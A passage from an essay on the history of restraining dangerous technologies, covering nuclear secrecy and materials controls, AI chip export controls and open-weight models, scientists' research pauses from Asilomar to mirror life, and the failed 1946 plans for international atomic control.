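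Joliot refused. According to Weart's reconstruction, Joliot's group disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read an American press report that wrongly said a Washington laboratory had already announced the same discovery.

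Their next paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number makes a chain reaction plausible. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

The plan might have succeeded if Fermi or Bohr had written to Joliot. The French decision depended partly on who else would withhold their results, and the people asking them to do so could not speak for American physicists.

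### The embargo of 1940

Szilárd kept trying after the war began. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they did not yet have established reputations. The government left the matter to the scientists.

That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor using natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the measurement suggested that carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him to keep the figure secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded him to agree. In May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper predicting that reactors would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could fission. The element was plutonium, which was later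 used in the Nagasaki bomb.

In June, however, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described. They had not realized that their work was relevant to fission. Scientists in any field can withhold a dangerous result only if they know it is dangerous, and warning them spreads the knowledge further.

British scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used the alarm to persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. France was collapsing at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. The army gradually took over the system, which its founders had expected to end soon after the war.

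### Did secrecy mislead the Germans?

In her study for MIRI, Grace thought that secrecy probably slowed the Germans but may have mattered little. The strongest argument that it mattered concerns the secret measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the measurement might have changed the course of the war.

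Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the usual account of that mistake. They give absorption in millibarns, which measure how likely an atom is to capture a neutron. One German physicist had calculated that a chain reaction needed a moderator with an absorption below 7.8. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured 9.2 for the best graphite available in Germany, and estimated 7.5 for pure carbon after subtracting the effect of impurities. Using modern data, Park and colleagues put the graphite at 7.7 and pure carbon at about 3.2. The difference came mostly from boron, which Bothe missed because he looked for impurities in the ash of a burned sample, and boron escapes during burning. Fermi also found less than half the expected absorption when he tested ash that same month, and Szilárd guessed why.

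A German colleague of Bothe's found the boron in the graphite in April 1941. In its February 1942 review, the army mentioned impurities but judged it practically impossible to produce purer carbon. Germany had received no American petroleum coke, the raw material for the cleanest graphite, since January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke. The Americans had unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania and gave their order the highest wartime priority.

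A Siemens manager claimed after the war that his company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant graphite treated at higher temperatures, which would not have removed the boron. Fermi's figure might still have led the Germans to look harder for low-boron carbon a year earlier. But they would have needed hundreds of tons of it, so the shortage of material probably hindered them more than not having the figure. The secrecy also misled allies, since British reactor scientists continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

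### Why materials are easier to control

By 1945 Szilárd himself had stopped relying on secrecy. According to CERN Courier, he and James Franck, another refugee physicist, argued that nobody could keep the ideas behind the bomb secret and that governments should control fissionable material instead. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how, that autumn, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who opposed scientific secrecy set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details.

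A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. It behaves chemically almost exactly like the rest, so a factory must separate it using a mass difference of about one per cent. Plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Many of the entries in Ord's (2022) chart of the bomb's prerequisites are ways of obtaining one material or the other. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the wartime American separation plants ran for about a year to produce enough uranium-235 for the Hiroshima bomb, and would not have had enough for another until January 1946.

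Governments can inspect these plants and watch for sales of the equipment they need. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its secret nuclear programme as ordinary industrial machinery, and the group added such dual-use goods to its rules.

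Iraq also shows how the controls could limit a weapons program. Its engineers had revived calutrons, the huge electromagnetic separators that the Americans used in the 1940s. Dennis says Iraq might eventually have built a bomb this way but could never have become a major producer. Using the old method also helped Iraq, because foreign intelligence agencies had expected it to start with newer technology and misjudged what it was doing.

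The worst failure was Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a supplier to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of firms that made the parts. Pakistan used them to build an enrichment plant and tested its first bombs in 1998. From the 1980s Khan and his associates also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and middlemen in several countries. In 2003 American and allied agencies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its programme two months later.

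Some of this failure was political. The United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and until 1990 its presidents kept certifying to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Khan's customers got very different results. Khan offered Libya a complete system, but Dennis doubts that anybody there could have used it. Iran, with more engineers and more time, built thousands of centrifuges from Khan's design.

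### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

Libya's difficulty fits an argument that MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made about all nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Unlike explicit knowledge, which people can write down, *tacit knowledge* is skill that people gain through practice and pass on mostly in person. They argue that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge, so if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the technology.

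The physicists who began the Manhattan Project expected designing the bomb to be the simple part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy, according to The Independent, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand people. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed plans, yet its scientists took four years to build the industry and rework the methods. In the early 1950s the new American laboratory at Livermore had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests fizzled. Dennis reports that a good astrophysicist needs about ten years to become a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such people at the height of the Cold War.

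The best-known counterexample also comes from Livermore. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory's managers in the 1960s asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public sources. In less than three years they produced a plutonium design that the laboratory considered credible. But they did not have to build it, and laboratory staff calculated the results of the experiments they proposed.

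Other evidence also suggests that forgetting would not offer much protection. The first tests by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all worked, so beginners can learn enough by trying. Livermore's failures came partly from attempting unusual designs. People would also still know that a bomb is possible. Over time, equipment takes over work that once required skill. Dennis gives the example of a method for copying DNA, which once needed a gifted technician in each laboratory and now needs a machine that anyone can buy.

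Dennis concludes that missing skills slow a weapons programme without stopping it. Delay still gives diplomats time, and it can matter greatly after disarmament. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one factor that would make nuclear disarmament harder to reverse.

### Chips as the uranium of AI

AI developers have published many of their basic methods, and engineers who change employers take much of the rest with them. Hardware is therefore the most promising thing to control. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features.

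In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced computer chips. Three weeks later the government imposed export controls on the sale of such chips to China.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China the best AI chips and the tools to make them | Nvidia designed chips with slower connections that stayed within the limits |
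| October 2023 | Extended the rules to those chips | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion |
| August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200, for a 25 per cent share | The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026 |

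The controls have made computing power scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Nobody can say how much of that gap the controls caused, since American companies were already ahead and had more to spend.

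US limits on chip exports have not stopped China from building capable models. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first limits. Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad and bought smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

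AI chips are harder to control than uranium in some ways. Factories make millions of them a year for ordinary customers, and smuggled chips emit no radiation that could give them away. Someone with older chips can also make up for it by using more of them, at greater expense, whereas no quantity of natural uranium will make a bomb without enrichment. Governments have also been less consistent about chips. The American government has treated them both as a danger to national security and as something to sell for a share of the revenue, much as it once put Pakistan's help in Afghanistan ahead of stopping Pakistan from building a bomb.

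Nuclear suppliers also have a different aim. They try to keep new states from getting the bomb, while the chip controls are meant to keep China behind as American companies go as fast as they can. The chip controls may satisfy people who fear Chinese AI, but for people who fear AI no matter who builds it, they mainly change who builds it first, unless governments use their control over the chip supply to enforce a limit on everyone.

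### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has trained a model, controls on chips protect much less. Training produces a file of numbers called *weights*, and a copy works as well as the original. Some developers publish their weights. Users of these *open-weight* models can run them on their own or rented hardware, train away the safeguards, and keep using them whatever the developer later decides.

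In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Using a broader index of capabilities, it put the lag at about three months in October 2025 and about four months in May 2026. The methods differ, so these figures are not an exact measure of how fast the gap narrowed. Scores may also overstate what open models can do, if their developers concentrate on the abilities that public tests measure.

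Even so, a company that keeps a dangerous capability to itself may have only a few months before anyone can download something similar. A cautious company could use that time to help software makers fix the weaknesses its model finds, but it would hardly be enough to stockpile a new vaccine. The length of the delay depends on companies continuing to release models for download, which they could stop doing for commercial reasons or because a government told them to.

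### Suleyman's dilemma

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its AI business, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that containment looks impossible but is necessary. He uses "containment" more broadly than most people do, to mean a society's ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage.

Containment looks impossible to him because useful technologies have almost always become cheaper and spread. AI and synthetic biology have many uses, improve quickly and give small groups great power. Governments want them for security, companies for profit and scientists for recognition. He treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception, but notes that they are extraordinarily expensive and that the world still came close to disaster several times.

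He thinks it is necessary because, without it, small groups might use the technologies to kill enormous numbers of people, or governments might try to prevent this by watching everyone all the time. He doesn't think giving up the technologies would solve the problem either, because societies need them to keep up living standards. He therefore proposes combining many partial measures, from safety research and audits to treaties, and values chokepoints such as chips mainly as a way to gain time.

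The need to contain a technology doesn't make containment possible. Suleyman's argument works better as a case for effort, because even a small chance of success justifies a great deal of work if failure would be catastrophic. It is less useful for choosing among the measures, some of which conflict. Stricter secrecy, for example, would make outside audits harder. Suleyman has also spent his career building the technology he says society must contain, so he understands the difficulty well but has an interest in solutions that leave room for companies like his.

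### What containment costs

Secrecy keeps information from people who are supposed to check those in power, and from scientists. *To the Grave*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that George Marshall, as Secretary of Defense, refused to tell the congressional committee responsible for nuclear weapons how many the country had, although it had a legal right to know. In 1945, Vannevar Bush warned President Truman about a secret arms race and added that keeping scientific secrets from Russia meant keeping them from most American scientists too. The benefit of secrecy may also be small. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that it is easy to doubt whether all the tiny deletions in declassified documents do much to stop proliferation, although he thinks some secrets have real value.

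Keeping everything about the atomic bomb secret was never practical. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how the bomb had been built. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives several reasons for publishing it, including that the Soviets could probably find out most of it anyway and that one official account would make clear what people could discuss. AI companies could do something similar by publishing test results and safety methods while protecting their weights. But keeping weights private also protects a company's profits, and outsiders can't easily tell whether security or profit came first. If only a few companies hold the most capable models, they also decide who may study and use them.

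Controls can also push other countries to become self-sufficient. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the American bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. It might have built one anyway, because its leaders wanted the status and doubted they could always depend on American protection.

China was already building up its chip industry before the chip controls, and had set up a national fund for it in 2014. The controls made the work more urgent and gave domestic manufacturers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team, including former engineers from the Dutch company ASML, had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of chipmaking machine. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for that was 2028, but people close to the project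 thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the controls of October 2022 will have held China back for about eight years, but will also have helped create a rival that no longer depends on anything the United States can withhold.

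## Do pauses agreed among scientists hold?

The physicists who kept fission papers out of the journals in 1940 continued their experiments. In 1974 molecular biologists went further and asked one another to stop certain experiments.

The experiments used *recombinant DNA*, genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg's group at Stanford University worked out how to join bacterial DNA to DNA from a virus that can cause cancer in animals. An obvious next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In 1971, while the work was in progress, Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to tell him how dangerous he thought this would be. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put that step on hold. His group published its method in 1972.

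By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had developed a much easier method. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, he was shocked to find that other researchers were requesting materials for the kind of virus experiment he had given up.

### The moratorium of 1974

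In the July 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For a third type, which used other animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the halt to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading, and they proposed an international meeting in early 1975.

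The request was therefore narrow and came with a plan for ending the pause. According to *The Asilomar Conference*, a study by Grace (2015) for MIRI, the signatories kept the list short partly to improve the chance that others would accept it.

Many scientists protested and nobody enforced the moratorium, but Grace and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that everyone complied. They can only mean everyone whose work other scientists could see. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), Soviet biologists who attended the Asilomar meeting that followed had agreed to create biological weapons in return for more funding. A secret laboratory could have ignored the moratorium without the other scientists at the meeting finding out.

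That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), about 150 people came. Most were American scientists, and 16 were journalists. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt anyone, which frightened many of the scientists into wanting rules. The organisers doubted that the meeting would agree on anything, so they had planned to issue the recommendations as their own. But participants insisted on a vote and approved the recommendations overwhelmingly. Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against. Cohen later said that people had been afraid to speak their minds, so the agreement may have looked broader than it was.

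The conference ended the moratorium after seven months. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that scientists instead build containment into every experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They still considered a few experiments too dangerous to do.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines in July 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria that would struggle to live outside the laboratory. At the middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive an escape. A millilitre of dense culture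 can contain a billion bacteria, so spilling one would still leave about ten survivors. Riskier experiments therefore needed both kinds of containment.

NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as scientists made huge numbers of recombinant organisms and nothing serious happened. Berg and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer wrote in 1995 that most of these experiments were no longer regulated and that good high schools taught some of them.

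### A model of restraint or a way to avoid regulation?

Grace compared Asilomar with efforts to prepare for the dangers of AI and found some similarities. The risk was new and hard to estimate, and scientists could not safely learn about it by making mistakes. It differed in that leading scientists in the field organised the response, and the experiments they feared were already possible. She found no sign that they had prepared for anything fifteen or more years away.

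Grace considers it a mixed success. The organisers achieved nearly everything they set out to do, but the danger turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody can tell whether the precautions would have worked. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed. She also points out that the value of a precaution depends on how bad one failure would be. If organisms escape about once a month, procedures that halve the rate will halve the harm from a stomach bug, but they will delay the disaster by only about a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation.

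Admirers regard Asilomar as a model. The National Library of Medicine says that the moratorium briefly slowed research, but that standard rules then helped the work proceed safely and reassured the public. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes how people came to remember the meeting as proof that scientists can govern themselves.

Critics think scientists organised the meeting largely to keep lawmakers out, and Grace found that attendees often gave this motive too. The effort mostly worked, since Congress passed no law on the research. But the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned some of the work and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists, contrary to the National Library of Medicine's claim that no local proposal became law.

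At Asilomar's opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said the meeting would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends". According to Inf'OGM (2025), the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer made a similar complaint in 1975. Berg said these subjects were left out because the participants had no control over germ warfare and could not settle every future ethical question in a few days.

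I think the critics are right about the motive, but it doesn't discredit the rules. Fear of Congress made scientists accept stricter limits than many of them wanted. The narrow agenda probably also made agreement possible, since the participants could compare the hazards of experiments but had no common way to decide whether parents should be able to choose their children's genes. But it also left scientists without an agreement on human genetic engineering when it became practical forty years later.

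In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. They drafted separate statements called "entreaties" rather than agreeing on a single set of rules. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the organisers required at least 30 participants to sign an entreaty before they would publish it. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* counts 27 published entreaties, on subjects from synthetic cells to the use of AI in biology. Each needed signatures from only a tenth of the participants, and no funder had promised to enforce them, whereas NIH had done so for the earlier rules in 1976. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*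 (2025) reported a statement from campaigners who objected to scientists regulating themselves at all.

### Influenza: from a promise to a ban

Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* uses "an Asilomar" to mean scientists halting their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. It finds at least two, and several other possible examples. The 2012 pause in influenza research nearly fits the definition.

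In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each reported making a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked them to leave out details when they published. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both men, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work. It lasted a year because governments needed longer to decide on rules. The pause delayed new experiments but did not prevent publication of the results that had caused the alarm. During that year the board changed its mind, and journals published both papers.

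The argument resumed in 2014 after accidents at American government laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October the White House halted new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch. The halt affected 21 projects, though NIH later let 10 resume. The halt ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. By 2019 reviewers had approved work of this kind by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

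After the COVID-19 pandemic, many people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a biological agent harmful new properties. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports that the suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). Critics thought this was excessive, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

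The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. The United States Government (2026) released the policy in July. It lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, and forbids federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce one and could seriously harm society. If research might meet this definition, an independent board must first confirm that it doesn't. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of this kind. It was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

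The policy's effect depends heavily on how officials interpret its wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the result could be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed it, partly because it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But it can't stop such work everywhere. The government admits it would need new legislation to cover all privately funded research, and other countries can make their own choices.

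### Genome editing: a norm that one man broke

By 2015 CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool, had made it realistic to edit the DNA of human embryos. Heritable editing changes the child's descendants as well as the child. In March 2015 Berg and Baltimore joined other scientists in urging researchers not to try it in patients. That December an international summit, which Baltimore chaired, declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Neither statement had any legal force. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies said that trials might be acceptable one day, under strict conditions.

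In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. He had told several American scientists about his plans. Some objected privately, but none spoke out publicly. Pollack's telephone call had worked in 1971 because Berg cared what his colleagues thought and was willing to stop. He Jiankui apparently expected people to admire him once the children were born.

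A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally. Earlier that year 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, had called for a global moratorium. They proposed that each government promise to allow no heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide for itself. Other scientists who condemned He Jiankui opposed the moratorium, partly because they doubted that anyone could enforce it and feared it would be hard to lift.

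No global moratorium followed, but national laws had much of the same effect. China made it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has barred the drug regulator since 2015 from considering any application for a trial that would involve implanting one. No other edited births are publicly known. The norm may now be harder to maintain, because investors have become interested. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. The same year, three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

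### Mirror life: stopping before anyone can start

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would be built from the opposite forms. Kate Adamala and John Glass, who build artificial cells, began working towards one in about 2018. By December 2024 they had joined 36 other scientists in asking everyone to stop trying to make one.

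Adamala and Glass say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they rarely favour bans, but that nobody should develop mirror life unless strong evidence shows the risks to be acceptable. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to check it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that it would find less usable food, though the scientists thought a sufficiently robust one might thrive anyway. Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so these risks are inferred from ordinary biology.

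The scientists estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments. They did not ask anyone to stop research on mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. This makes their proposal easy to accept, since laboratories can keep the research likely to produce something useful soon.

Officials responded quickly by the standards of the earlier cases. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms. According to 虎嗅网, no government had yet passed a law against creating them, and scientists disagreed about a ban. The Russian-language site kz24.news, in *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, reports that the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July for preventing the creation of mirror life, and that specialists discussed the subject at a conference in Singapore in September.

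### What made the difference

| Halt | Who called it | How long it lasted | Who enforced it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven scientists | Seven months | Nobody | Agreement on safety rules |
| Flu experiments, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | One year | Nobody | New rules in several countries |
| Flu, SARS and MERS funding, 2014 | The White House | Three years | American funders | A new review process |
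| Dangerous gain-of-function research, 2025 | President Trump | In force in October 2026 | American funders | Officials are replacing it with a funding ban |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Scientists, then governments | Still in place, with one known breach | National laws | Has not ended |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Still in place | American funders since 2026 | Has not ended |

Both short voluntary pauses held, and both fields were small. The 39 flu researchers came from most of the laboratories that could do the work. In 1974 the signatories included the inventors of the new method, and a scientist who ignored them would have had trouble publishing or keeping their respect. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that such agreements would be harder today because fields are larger and more competitive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance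 to reduce technology risk* found only six cases of self-governance that seemed comparable to AI. It lists a small field among the conditions that make such efforts more likely, along with obvious risks, a threat of government action and support from gatekeepers such as journals. CRISPR, by contrast, was available to thousands of laboratories, and one scientist who disagreed was enough for restraint to fail.

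Control of research funding matters more for lasting rules than for short pauses. The 1974 moratorium held without it, but NIH could make nearly every American biologist follow the 1976 guidelines by threatening to withhold grants. The same power let the White House stop flu experiments in 2014 even though some researchers objected. But funders can only withdraw money they provide, so they have much less power over a start-up with private investors.

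The common explanation that the 1974 moratorium was easy because nobody stood to profit is only partly true. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes commercial hopes for the technique even before the conference. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But the moratorium delayed only a few types of experiment, for seven months, so they lost little by it. Companies later followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, and more strictly than most universities did, because they could afford to and an accident would have been expensive. Berg also thought the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research. Profit can therefore help people keep rules that let the work continue, but it can also make the work much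 harder to stop, which was a difficulty for the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development.

The pauses of 1974, 2012 and 2014 were meant to be temporary. They gained time, which was useful when people had a specific task to do in it, as they did before the Asilomar conference. The flu researchers who paused in 2012 used their year less well. They resumed before anyone had settled which experiments were worth the risk, and the dispute returned within two years.

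Campaigners against heritable editing and mirror life both want to prevent the work indefinitely, but a breach would be far more dangerous with mirror life. He Jiankui harmed or endangered three children, yet the norm against his work survived and may even have become stronger. Geoengineering opponents have blocked outdoor experiments for years, and an occasional failure would not defeat their aim either, because a small test would not commit anyone to cooling the planet. A self-replicating mirror bacterium, however, might spread irreversibly after one escape. So far nobody has been able to defy the campaigners by making one. If the campaigners' estimate is right, nobody will be able to until at least the mid-2030s, when other people may be running the laboratories.

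## Do treaties and laws restrain a technology that states want?

A pause among scientists works only if scientists make the decisions. By the end of 1945 governments controlled the atomic bomb, so physicists who wanted to prevent an arms race needed a treaty. In 1946 the American government owned every atomic bomb in the world, and for several months it discussed giving them up.

### The plans of 1946

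In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose a policy for controlling atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer was their physicist. They concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries with their own uranium mines and reactors from making bombs, because the same plants can serve peaceful or military purposes.

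The consultants' plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Any country caught running such a plant itself would have no innocent explanation. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain a great advantage by seizing those on its own soil. Countries could still have power stations that used fuel the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. The United States would hand over its information and factories in stages, and its bombs last. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants left out punishments because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

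President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Department of Energy calls this his one major change, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes others. Baruch left mining and refining to private companies and wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans did not know how far its bomb project had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything comparable.

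Baruch presented his plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on making, keeping or using atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months, work out controls afterwards, and punish violators under their own laws. Only the United States had any bombs, so it wanted inspections to begin before it disarmed, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side's preferred order would have left the other exposed until the second step was complete.

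On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the vote as a triumph for the United States. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* had reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were privately unhappy with American inflexibility, so some of the support was reluctant. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and by early 1947 it had failed.

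### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they had little reason to give up much to avoid an arms race. General Groves of the Manhattan Project thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

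A trade-off between transparency and security is the obstacle most likely to recur with other technologies. Inspectors thorough enough to find a secret Soviet bomb project would also have learned where to attack it. American war planners struggled to choose Soviet targets because they knew so little about the country, and several American generals favoured a preventive war. Openness was risky for the Americans too, because it might have revealed how few bombs they had, which was only 13 at the end of 1947.

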